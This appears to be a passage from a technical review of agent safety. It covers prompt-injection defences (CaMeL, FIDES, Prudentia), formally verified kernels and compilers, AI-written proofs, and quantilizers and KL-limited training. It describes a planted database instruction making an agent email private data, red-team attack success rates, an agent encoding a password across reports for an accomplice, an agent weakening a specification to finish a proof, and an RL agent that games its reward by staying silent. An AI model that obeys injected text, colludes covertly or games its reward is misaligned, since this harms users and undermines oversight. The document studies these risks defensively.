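The protection can disappear when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, in which the first agent passed a summary of database records to a second agent as part of its instructions. The second agent's planner treated the summary as trusted, so an instruction planted in the database made the agent email private data to an outsider. The researchers prove that, under mild assumptions, any such hierarchy of agents with an untrusted source lacks control-flow integrity, even if each agent has it individually. They repaired the system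 by passing instructions and data between agents through separate channels.

### What CaMeL costs

Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. CaMeL also needs more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, with GPT-4o, the median task took 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens under CaMeL as it did without a defence.

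Other researchers have measured losses much larger than seven points. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested small, cheap models on three of AgentDojo's four groups of tasks. With CaMeL, the share of tasks completed fell from 77% to 53% for GPT-5.4-mini, from 63% to 28% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 67% to 26% for GPT-4o-mini. Peters-Gill and colleagues used a different benchmark, in which teams of agents answer questions about industrial equipment. CaMeL reduced task completion by 21.6 points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Separating the channels between agents lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest.

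Those last figures are for CaMeL without policies. When Garby and colleagues turned on its policy checks for the banking tasks, completion fell by about half, to 37.5%. The checks stopped every attack, but they also blocked many legitimate tasks users had requested.

Better models write better programs, so part of the loss should shrink. The rest comes from writing the program before seeing any data. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most failures had this cause. In some, the need for another step became clear only after a tool returned its result. An ordinary agent can add the step, while CaMeL can follow only the branches the planner anticipated. In others, a tool couldn't find the requested dates or machine and returned data for a similar one, and the program continued with the wrong data. The planner also has to know the format of every tool's output in advance, so the researchers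 had to add this information to the tool descriptions.

Planning in advance is hardest for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write branches for events such as a cookie notice or a failed click. An average program had 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 on AgentDojo, and roughly half of its steps were fallbacks that never ran. This approach kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. The branches also gave attackers more opportunities, because misleading content on the screen can send the program down the wrong branch without adding a step. Policies help little here, because a click at certain coordinates may be harmless on one page and disastrous on another.

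### Microsoft's information-flow control

Microsoft researchers tried to recover some of this lost flexibility by letting the planner see data when it has to. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system that plans one step at a time. Every piece of data has one label recording whether it is trusted and another listing who may read it. Anything derived from several pieces gets their combined restrictions, so if Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

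When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES hides it in a variable. The planner receives only the variable's name, which it can pass to another tool. It can also open the variable, but everything it does afterwards counts as untrusted, and the policy blocks consequential actions such as payments. For simple questions, such as whether an email requests a meeting, the planner can instead query a quarantined model and restrict the answer to yes or no. The policy may accept that answer because it gives an attacker control of only one bit.

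Costa and colleagues prove a narrower property than Garby and colleagues do. Their theorem rules out direct copying of secret data to public places, but not leaks through the agent's choice of actions. If an agent emails the bank only when the balance is low, anyone who sees the email learns that the balance is low. Preventing such leaks would essentially bar the agent from any publicly visible action once it had read a secret, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

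The table shows the percentage of AgentDojo tasks each design completed with GPT-4o when nobody attacked. The last column weights each group by its number of tasks.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Chat | All 97 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 82 |
| Ordinary, with policy checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41 |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 61 |
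| FIDES, with policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 52 |

The total loss is about 30 points. Roughly 21 of them come from the redesign, because GPT-4o often mishandled the variables, and the other 9 come from the policy checks. A stronger model recovers much of the loss from the redesign. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES with policy checks completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. The policy checks cause the largest losses in banking and chat, where more than 40% of the tasks require the agent to decide what to do from the data it reads.

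The checks also made FIDES more secure. The ordinary agent let 152 attacks succeed. FIDES without the checks let 21 succeed, about as many as an agent with a simple, unproven defence that switches off tools the task doesn't need. With the checks, no attacks succeeded.

That zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because AgentDojo uses a fixed list of attacks. GPT-5.5 without any special defence also resisted all 949 attacks on a version of the benchmark adapted for teams of agents, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against taking this as general robustness. The argument for CaMeL and FIDES has to rest on their design, which limits the damage even from untried attacks.

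### Counting human approvals

Kolluri and colleagues, most of them also at Microsoft, argue that such comparisons are unfair to the protected agents. Many real agents ask a person before they do anything consequential. In Visual Studio Code, for example, GitHub's Copilot Chat can read files on its own but needs the user's permission for other actions. The benchmarks let an unprotected agent act as if someone had approved every step, while a protected agent fails the task if it needs to ask for approval.

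They therefore count how often a person would have to approve an action. The unprotected agent needs approval for every consequential action, while a protected agent needs it only when an action breaks the policy. The results below are for OpenAI's o3-mini on AgentDojo.

| Agent | Tasks completed without any approval | Approvals across all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.3% | 48 |
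| Ordinary, with policy checks | 35.5% | 32 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 19 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | about 17 |

Prudentia is Kolluri and colleagues' improved version of FIDES. Its planner knows the policies and can take them into account when planning, and it can ask the user to approve a piece of data instead of each action. If a trusted colleague emails a list of ten chores, the user approves the email once instead of approving ten actions.

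By this measure the ranking reverses, and the guarantee increases what an agent can do alone. This is a good argument against the usual comparison for any company that would otherwise require approval for each action. It does not apply to a company willing to let a tested but unproven agent act without asking, which would still face the full loss of up to 30 points. Kolluri and colleagues also acknowledge that people may want to approve actions for reasons other than attacks, such as the model misunderstanding the request. If a bank's staff would check every payment anyway, the guarantee saves them no work.

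The measure also assumes that people notice and reject every malicious action. Tired users miss some, so the unprotected agent's 48 approvals are probably less safe than Prudentia's 17, as well as more annoying.

### Giving up the general-purpose agent

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that an agent built on current language models can handle arbitrary tasks and still offer a reliable guarantee. They recommend building agents for narrower purposes, so that outside text cannot trigger any consequential action. Their six design patterns include Willison's pair of models, CaMeL's program, and four simpler ones.

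| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing by way of the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any data | Change the content of a planned email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only, say, yes or no | Get a wrong answer about the attacker's own document |
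| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence which data the system looks up |

A customer-service agent built as an action selector can send people a link to their last order or to the password settings, but it can't read a supplier's reply and work out what went wrong with a delivery. Many businesses lose little by this, because they never wanted the agent to do anything else. An agent that finds invoices and sends them to the accounts department also loses little under map-reduce. An attacker can still get a malicious file treated as an invoice, but they could have achieved that by sending a fake invoice.

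The patterns still depend on well-chosen restrictions. For programming agents, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest reducing untrusted documentation to a strict format, for example one that limits function names to 30 characters. Willison (2025), in a post also titled *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, wondered whether an inventive attacker could fit a harmful instruction into such a name. A yes-or-no answer leaves much less room for an instruction than 30 characters of free text.

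### What large developers use, and how often attacks succeed

The defences that large developers describe consist mostly of training, filters, testing and human approval. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft strengthens the instructions it gives its models, marks untrusted text so models can recognise it, and runs a detection service called Prompt Shields. It also developed FIDES. Anthropic adds safeguards to the model in its browser extension and tests the combination against an attacker program that tries many known techniques. PYMNTS reports that about 1% of these attacks succeeded against an earlier version, which is still a meaningful risk.

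Published success rates for prompt injection attacks have fallen quickly. The Decoder reports that no attacks succeeded in 129 browser scenarios against Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026. On a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic lists resistance to prompt injection among the model's largest safety gains for agents.

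These rates depend heavily on the kind of agent and how many attempts the attacker gets. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in one coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them. A developer who published only the coding result, or only the rate for a single attempt, would badly mislead users about their risk.

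Open competitions are a harder test than a developer's own scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues describe one in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that the attackers were running out of ideas. The attackers could read the conversation leading up to the attack, which real attackers usually can't, so in that respect the rates overstate the danger. The competition now takes place regularly, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, describes a three-week public contest with large prizes for attacks on agents as companies deploy them.

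Even a 0.5% success rate is worrying when attackers can easily try many times. If it applied to real email, an attacker who sent the same message to 10,000 people's agents could expect about 50 successes. CaMeL would keep those 50 agents from taking any step outside their plans, however good the message was. That protection is worth a loss of 7 points, and probably 13, for an agent that can move money or read confidential files. CaMeL is much less useful for an agent that only reads web pages and answers questions, because the main danger there is a false answer, which CaMeL does not prevent.

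## Verified operating systems and compilers

CaMeL's protection depends on its interpreter, which can contain bugs like any other software. Formal verification, which uses machine-checked proofs to show that a program meets its specification, can rule out such bugs even in an operating system or a compiler, and the verified program can run about as fast as an unverified one. Until recently, specialists needed years to prove the correctness of programs that took months to write, but in 2026 AI agents wrote several such proofs in weeks.

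### A proof about nine lines of code

This function returns the largest number in a list `a` of length `n`:

```
int largest(int a[], int n) {
    int m = a[0];
    int i = 1;
    while (i < n) {
        if (a[i] > m) m = a[i];
        i = i + 1;
    }
    return m;
}
```

A suitable specification is that, for any non-empty list, the function finishes and returns a number that is in the list and at least as large as every other number in it. Without the requirement that the number be in the list, a function that always returned the largest number the computer can store would meet the specification.

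Tests can't cover every case, since there are about 10⁹⁶ possible lists of just ten 32-bit numbers. A proof covers them all by means of an invariant, a statement that stays true however often the loop repeats. Here the invariant is that `i` lies between 1 and `n`, and `m` is the largest of the first `i` numbers. The proof has four steps:

1. At the start, `i` is 1 and `m` is the first number, so the invariant holds.
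2. If the invariant holds before a repetition, it holds afterwards. The function looks at the next number and copies it into `m` only if it is larger, so `m` is now the largest of the first `i` + 1 numbers. The function then adds one to `i`.
3. The loop stops when `i` equals `n`, and the invariant then makes `m` the largest number in the whole list.
4. The loop must stop, because `i` grows by one each time.

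A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules of logic, no matter who wrote the proof or how. If the programmer had typed `<` instead of `>` in the fifth line, step 2 would be false and the checker would reject the proof. But it can't check whether the specification describes what anybody wanted.

### The seL4 kernel

The kernel is the part of an operating system with unlimited access to the hardware, so one mistake in it can expose everything on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel, a very small kernel that mainly divides memory and processor time among programs and passes messages between them. Device drivers, file systems and network software run outside it as ordinary programs.

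In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported the first complete proof that a general-purpose kernel meets its specification. They described the kernel at three levels of detail. For example, the abstract specification lets the scheduler choose any program that is ready to run. A more detailed specification requires it to choose the one with the highest priority and to alternate between programs of equal priority. The C code does this with queues and pointers. The researchers proved that each level does only what the level above allows. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel therefore never crashes or enters an infinite loop, whatever the programs running on it do.

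A kernel is much harder to verify than `largest` because its functions share data, and each has to preserve invariants that the others rely on. seL4 needed more than 150 invariants. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, give the effort for each part of the project:

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
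| Proving that the C code meets the specification | 20.5 |
| Proving a faster way to pass messages | 0.4 |
| Proving security properties | 4.1 |
| Proving that the compiled code matches the C code | 2 |

The original seL4 kernel had 8,700 lines of C, and its proof had 200,000 lines. Building the kernel and proving the C code correct cost about $3.1 million, or $362 per line of C. The proof took 20.5 person-years, but about 9 of those went into tools and research that later projects could reuse. Klein and colleagues estimated that proving a similar kernel would take six person-years.

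The security proofs took less work because the researchers could prove most properties about the simple abstract specification, and the existing proof guaranteed that those properties also held for the C code. Proving that programs can't change data without permission took only about seven person-months.

Early use of the kernel exposed 16 defects in the C code before the proof of that code began in earnest, and the proof exposed another 144. Many were typing mistakes or misreadings of the specification, but Klein and colleagues say that many of the simple mistakes could have crashed the kernel or made it insecure. More testing would surely have found some of them, since the code was still new.

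Every later change to the kernel requires changes to the proof. One new operation that combined several existing ones took a day to write and less than a week to prove. A new kind of permission for replying to messages affected less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to prove, because it broke invariants throughout the kernel.

### What seL4 lost in speed and features

Programs on a microkernel constantly send each other messages, so the usual measure of speed is the number of processor cycles per message. In 2009 seL4 took 224 cycles, using optimised code that the team had not yet verified. An unverified kernel with a hand-written message path took 206. Verifying the seL4 code uncovered defects, and the checks needed to fix them raised the figure to 259 cycles. Further work lowered it to 227, while the best unverified version of seL4 took 188. The verified version was therefore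 21% slower, or about 0.07 microseconds per message on that processor.

seL4 compares better with other microkernels. Heiser (2022), in *Security is no excuse for poor performance!*, cites two outside studies of the time needed to send a message and receive a reply. In one, seL4 took 986 cycles, while the unverified kernels Fiasco.OC and Zircon took 2,717 and 8,157. In the other, the figures were 1,450, 3,057 and 8,151. These differences reflect many design choices, so they don't show that proof makes a kernel faster, but they do show that a verified kernel can be fast. Earlier projects paid far more. In the 1970s the developers of a kernel called UCLA Secure Unix simplified it to make a proof feasible, which made it about ten times slower, and they finished only a fifth of the proofs about its code. A later project, Verisoft, accepted a hundredfold slowdown.

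The design restrictions were more serious. To make the proof feasible, the programmers avoided several common features of C, including `goto` statements and calls through function pointers. The kernel also ignores interrupts from devices except at a few chosen points, because the proof has to cover everything that could happen at each interruption.

According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, seL4 can run on several processor cores, but the proof covers only one core, and the multicore proof is still in progress. The existing proof also assumes that devices can't write directly to memory, or that the user trusts the ones that can. Fast disks and network cards normally do this. seL4's *Verified Configurations* explains that the verified versions are fewer and more specific than the available ones because proving still takes longer than programming.

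A microkernel like seL4 also does much less than an ordinary operating system. People who want files, networking or a display have to add software that usually has no proofs. They can run Linux in a virtual machine on seL4, which protects other programs from Linux's bugs but doesn't fix them.

### The CompCert compiler

A compiler translates a program into machine code, and a mistake in translation can break a correct program. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the source program allows. The project took about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines of proof and code, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) reports that the proofs are eight times as long as the compiler.

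CompCert produces somewhat slower code than GCC, a popular unverified compiler with several levels of optimisation. According to CompCert's own manual, its code runs at about 90% of the speed of GCC 11's level 1 code on 64-bit ARM processors. *Optimizations and security in the CompCert verified compiler* (Monniaux, 2023) compares an improved version of CompCert with GCC at level 2 on a common ARM processor. Programs compiled with the improved CompCert needed 10% more cycles on average, but the results ranged from 23% fewer to 87% more.

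Some CompCert users would otherwise compile with less optimisation than GCC applies at level 2. *Simple, light, yet formally verified, global common subexpression elimination* (2021) explains that aircraft engineers often switch off almost all optimisation to make certification easier. CompCert lets them use some of it again. AbsInt's *Formally verified compilation* quotes the engine maker MTU Friedrichshafen, whose calculated processor load was about 28% lower with CompCert than with its conventional compiler. AbsInt sells CompCert and chose the quotation, but a gain is plausible for users who had switched off most optimisation. A guarantee can increase capability when the alternative is a strict precaution, as with agents that would otherwise need a person's approval.

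Random testing gave unusually direct evidence of what CompCert's proof achieved. In 2011 Yang and colleagues published Csmith, a program that writes random C programs and compares how different compilers translate them. They reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to compiler developers, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for some valid program. CompCert had such bugs too, but mainly in its front end, which reads the source program and which the proof didn't yet cover. They reported finding optimisation bugs in all the other compilers but none in CompCert. After CompCert's developers fixed the bugs it did have, six years of processor time turned up no more wrong code.

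seL4's developers experimented with CompCert and rejected it. In a forum thread, *Compiling seL4 with CompCert*, one of them explains that it made the kernel slower and that its proof uses a different logic, so the two proofs might rest on different assumptions about C. They kept GCC and wrote a tool that proves, for each compiled kernel, that the machine code matches the C code. This avoids having to verify GCC and keeps most of its optimisations.

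### Attacks on a drone and a helicopter

From 2012 to 2017 the US defence research agency DARPA tested verified software on real vehicles in a programme called HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems). At the start, hired attackers took control of an ordinary quadcopter. Researchers then rebuilt its software, using proofs for some parts and safer programming languages for others, and the attackers could no longer take it over, even with the source code.

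The programme's larger vehicle was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Engineers put seL4 on its mission computer and moved the existing software into separate compartments. They gave the attackers full control of the compartment that ran the camera, but the attackers couldn't get out of it. During a flight in February 2017, malicious camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked the computer. They disabled some subsystems but didn't affect the safety of the flight.

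Most of the helicopter's software remained unverified, and the design needed a proof only for the small part that kept the compartments separate. *The seL4 Microkernel* (Heiser, 2024) lists this gradual rebuilding of older systems among seL4's typical uses. The trials are good evidence for the approach as a whole but weaker evidence for the proofs, because nobody tried the same attacks on a helicopter with the same compartments and a well-tested but unverified kernel.

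### Bugs outside the proof

In 2017 Fonseca and colleagues examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified systems that keep data consistent across several computers. They found 16 bugs, some of which could crash a server or return wrong results. Eleven were in unverified code that connected the verified part to the network, the disk or other software. Three were in the specifications, and two were in the tools that ran the proofs. Fonseca's team found no mistakes in the verified protocols.

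These results support both the proofs and further testing. The proofs had worked where they applied, so testers could concentrate on the small amount of code around them. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing tool that could automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs. seL4's developers still run tests too, partly to check code that the proof assumes to be correct.

A specification can also omit a property that users care about. The specification of `largest`, for instance, doesn't cover running time. The function may take slightly longer on a rising list than on a falling one, because on a rising list it copies a new number into `m` at every step. Someone who timed the function precisely could learn something about a secret list, even though the function meets its specification.

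seL4 had the same problem on a larger scale. In 2013 its developers published a proof of confidentiality, which says that one program can't learn another's secrets except through permitted channels. But processors keep recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, which programs share. A malicious program with access to a secret can fill part of the cache to signal a one and leave it alone to signal a zero. A second program measures how long its own data takes to load and reads the secret bit by bit. The proof doesn't exclude such timing channels. In 2018 researchers published Spectre, which exploited similar effects to steal data on most modern processors, and which didn't need a malicious program on the victim's side.

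*Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) describes the work to add the missing property. Whenever the processor switches between two programs that must stay separate, the kernel must clear the small caches and then wait until a fixed time, so that the time taken to clear them reveals nothing. It must also give each program its own part of the larger caches. Earlier tests found that x86 and ARM processors lacked some of the necessary instructions, so no software could close every timing channel on them. Researchers have since added the instructions to an experimental processor, and the proof for seL4 is still in progress.

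### How AI has changed the cost of proof

Kleppmann (2025) calculated in *Prediction* that seL4 had needed 23 lines of proof and half a person-day for every line of code. He guessed that only a few hundred people could write such proofs, and predicted that AI would make them common. The British research agency ARIA was already funding AI-written proofs. Kleppmann's reasoning was sound, because a proof checker automatically rejects a language model's mistakes and the model can try again.

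Early in 2026, researchers had Claude Code write about 6,000 lines of proof for part of a compiler. They gave advice and reviewed the results but wrote none of the proof themselves. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) compares the work with a related proof of 4,200 lines that had taken human experts several months. According to a June presentation from Lean (2026), the project behind a widely used proof language, Ilya Sergey used Claude to verify a safety check for the programming language Move. The verification took 39,000 lines and 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI.

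By September, two researchers had used Claude to verify xv6, a small operating system written for teaching. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports 2,153 hours of work by the agents and less than $3,000 in subscriptions, plus the rental of several cloud computers. Even verifying a second kernel like seL4, at an estimated six person-years, would have cost hundreds of times as much. But the $3,000 excludes the researchers' time. They wrote 6,058 prompts, which would take one person about three months at five minutes each.

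*SafeJIT* (2026) describes a small JavaScript engine that translates programs into machine code while they run. Such engines are a common source of security holes in browsers because they take shortcuts based on guesses about what kinds of data a program will use. In four weeks, agents guided by one researcher produced the engine and a proof that it never misuses memory, even when a guess is wrong. This property, called memory safety, is much weaker than the one proved for seL4, because a memory-safe engine can still compute wrong results.

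AI has also produced proofs about widely used software. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work uncovered bugs that had gone undetected for years, even though Google's OSS-Fuzz project continually tests these libraries with random inputs. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). The average per library is about 1.5 million lines, more than seven times the length of seL4's original proof.

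*Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, November 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's agents wrote more than three million lines of proof. The proofs verify the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, down to individual machine instructions.

AI has sped up the checking of mathematical proofs just as much. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes a formalization that took about eleven days. Mathematicians had already settled the theorem's statement, so Claude could concentrate on the proof. Programmers often have to start without a settled statement of what they need to prove about their code.

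### Deciding what to prove

Writing seL4's abstract specification took about four person-months, less than 2% of the effort of proving the C code correct. If AI could do the proving in two months, the specification would take twice as long as the proof. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, Hickey (2026) describes directing AI agents that produced software, a verified compiler and a processor design in five weeks. He focused on the statements to prove and the main design decisions, and no person reviewed the proofs.

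People can safely skip most of an AI-written proof because the checker will reject a false invariant, but they still need to read the final theorem and the definitions it uses. An agent that can't prove `largest` correct might drop the requirement that the answer is in the list and prove the rest. The Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) warns that AI-generated proofs need some tests before anyone relies on them. OpenAI had just released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with code for the proof language Lean, and in many cases nobody had yet run those tests systematically.

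A proof checker can also be wrong. In 2026, AI agents found faults in Lean's checker, including one that could let it accept a false proof. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a replacement that Claude wrote and proved consistent under close supervision. The replacement executes 31% fewer instructions than the official checker on Lean's main mathematics library, so verification did not slow the checker down in this case. Mistakes in the compiler or supporting software could still affect it, so users can run a second version written in another programming language and compare the results.

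Specifications take little effort to write when a trusted original exists. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes AI models translating 1,276 statements from a textbook into Lean and proving the translations correct. The models completed 97% on their own, work that would have taken people an estimated 2.5 person-years for the proofs alone. A program could generate the specifications automatically because a correct translation only has to match the original. General properties such as never misusing memory also take little effort to specify, because one definition applies to many programs.

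Specifying everything that users expect is much harder. Sison notes that nobody has yet proved that seL4's abstract specification matches its reference manual, 17 years after the original proof. In *Lean Squad*, Syme (2026) had agents write both the specifications and more than 1,200 theorems for three existing programs, and the agents found real bugs in a drone's autopilot. The method is useful for finding bugs but weaker as a guarantee, because an agent that infers the specification from the code may treat a programmer's mistake as intended. Topos Institute's *APAS-VERUS* (July 2026) describes the time people need to review code and proofs as the new bottleneck.

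Reducing the labour of proof should also recover some of the lost speed and features. Klein and colleagues saw no fundamental obstacle to verifying the optimisations behind the 188-cycle version of seL4, but thought that small gains in speed might not justify the labour. The ban on function pointers likewise made the proof easier, and Anthropic's 123 libraries show that agents can now prove at least some properties of code that nobody designed for verification. Protection against timing channels would still slow the system however easy the proof became, because the processor would have to clear its caches and wait at every switch between separated programs.

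## Bounding harm by limiting optimisation or by abstaining

Programmers can prove a compiler correct because they can state exactly what it should do, but nobody can write such a specification for a good business plan or a helpful answer. An agent that maximises an imperfect score may find a harmful way to raise it. Some methods therefore offer weaker guarantees. A quantilizer limits how far an agent can depart from behaviour that people already trust. Consensus sampling limits how much a few bad models can affect a group's answer. Conformal filtering deletes claims from an answer until the rest is likely enough to be true. Each method has a number the designer can set to trade capability for safety.

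### Quantilizers

Suppose an agent has to choose a marketing plan, using a formula that predicts each plan's profit but ignores the law. A maximiser picks the plan with the highest prediction, even if that plan is fraudulent. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed an alternative called the quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution p over plans, such as those that people might write, ranks the plans by expected utility, and picks at random from the best fraction q.

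An action within the best fraction has probability p(a)/q, and any other action has probability zero. (An action on the boundary gets part of its share.) So for every action a, the quantilizer's probability Q(a) satisfies

Q(a) ≤ p(a)/q

Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ p(a)·c(a)

The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. The proof works for every such cost, so the designer doesn't need to define harm. Setting c to 1 for disastrous actions and 0 for all others gives a bound on the risk of disaster.

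The table assumes that one base action in a million is disastrous and that utility is spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| q | Expected utility | Upper limit on the risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain imitation) | 0.5 | 1 in a million |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.0001 | 0.99995 | 1 in 100 |
| Maximiser | 1 | none |

At q = 0.01 the quantilizer loses only half a percent of the maximiser's utility, but the loss would often be larger if utilities were not evenly spread. If one plan in a million is brilliant and the rest are worthless, the same quantilizer picks the brilliant plan once in 10,000 attempts, because the limit on Q(a) applies to good actions too. The guarantee therefore reduces utility most when people want an agent to find something they would hardly ever have thought of.

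No strategy with the same guarantee has higher expected utility than the quantilizer. The guarantee has to hold even when a single action causes all the harm, so the probability of choosing any action, Q(a), can be at most p(a)/q. Expected utility is highest under this limit when the highest-ranked actions get the maximum probability, as they do in the quantilizer.

### Repeated choices

The bound weakens as the agent makes more choices. If each of 10,000 independent choices has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 63%. If people made those choices as they do in the base distribution, the chance would be 1%.

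The bound is weaker when harm arises from a combination of choices. Suppose an agent writes ten reports whose first letters spell a password for an accomplice. If the first letters of reports written by people are random, the chance of this happening by accident is about one in 141 trillion. But each letter has a 1 in 26 chance of being right, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may multiply that chance by up to 100, so the bound allows it to pick the right letter every time. Over n separate choices, the probability of harm can grow by a factor of up to (1/q)ⁿ, which at q = 0.01 reaches a million after three choices.

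The agent could instead rank complete plans and pick once from the best 1%, which keeps the factor at 100 however long the plan is. But good and bad choices mostly cancel out over a long plan, so the best 1% of plans are only slightly better than average. With 1,000 choices whose utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average utility per choice would be about 0.524, compared with 0.995 when the agent quantilizes each choice separately. A designer who wants protection against harmful combinations of choices therefore gives up nearly all of the improvement over imitation.

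### Dependence on the base distribution

A quantilizer can multiply the base distribution's risk by up to 1/q. If one base action in 100 is disastrous, the guarantee at q = 0.01 allows every action the quantilizer takes to be disastrous. MIRI also reports that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low utility. Suppose half of all ordinary actions have an unmeasured benefit of 1,000 and the other half an unmeasured harm of 1,000. Imitating them does no net harm on average, but the agent's score may favour the harmful half. The theorem then limits expected harm to 100 times the base average of 500, or 50,000, which excludes nothing because no action does more than 1,000 of harm.

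Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that a quantilizer has the best guarantee when there is a limit to how far the score can underrate an action, even if it can overrate one by any amount. Without that limit, large hidden benefits in the demonstrations can mask large hidden harms.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In one, the designer wanted a one-legged robot to hop forward but rewarded it for leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximise the reward fell over. In another, a pinball agent earned points by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers, trained on the best-scoring human demonstrations, did better than the maximisers on all three tasks. However, they clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping task, with q at 0.01, and did somewhat worse on the other two.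 The theorem applied only to pinball, so the experiments support the general idea more than the guarantee. *Quantilization*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

### Agents kept close to an imitation of people

Developers of language models already use something similar. They first train a model to predict text, then train it further to earn rewards, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, an average of the logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities:

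KL(new‖old) = Σ new(a) · ln(new(a)/old(a))

A quantilizer with q = 0.01 never raises an action's probability more than 100-fold, so its KL divergence from the base distribution is at most ln 100, or about 4.6. A KL limit does not guarantee the same cap for each action, because it restricts the average log ratio of new to base probability rather than the largest ratio. Under a KL limit of 10, an action with a base probability of one in a million could rise to about 76%, compared with 2.2% under a quantilizer with the same maximum divergence.

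A more basic problem is that the original model only imitates the people whose behaviour developers trust. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that limiting an agent's distance from the imitation may not limit its distance from those people. A careful imitator can't be certain what people would do in a new situation, so it gives some probability to actions they would never take, and an agent seeking reward can then choose those actions.

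The proof considers an idealised imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about people's behaviour and initially gives less weight to those that take longer to describe. Each hypothesis has a variant in which people behave the same way until some new event E happens, then do whatever gives the agent nearly the highest possible reward. Both versions predict the same behaviour until E happens, so no amount of data from before then can favour one over the other. If describing the event and the switch takes 20 extra bits, the variant keeps at least 2⁻²⁰, about a millionth, of the original's weight. The agent can therefore seek reward indefinitely after E while keeping its total KL divergence from the imitator within about 14 nats. More training data rules out events that have already happened, but simple new events keep occurring, so the safe KL limit grows extremely slowly as data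 is added.

Cohen and colleagues looked for the effect in Mixtral, an open language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher and rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive. With a KL limit of 20 per conversation, the agent learnt to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the reward model scored as neutral. Once the silence had begun, continuing it added almost no divergence. The agent with a limit of 10 partly did the same. With a limit of 10, an agent can do something in every conversation only if the original model does it in at least one conversation in about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers keep saying nothing even that often, so the agent had probably moved further from real teachers than one would expect from the limit. GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts and rated the original model's teacher better than the agent with the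 limit of 20 in 89% of them.

The experiment supports the claim that an agent can easily turn an imitator towards simple, inhuman behaviour. It did not test whether the highest-reward strategies are generally simple, and real language models differ from the idealised imitator.

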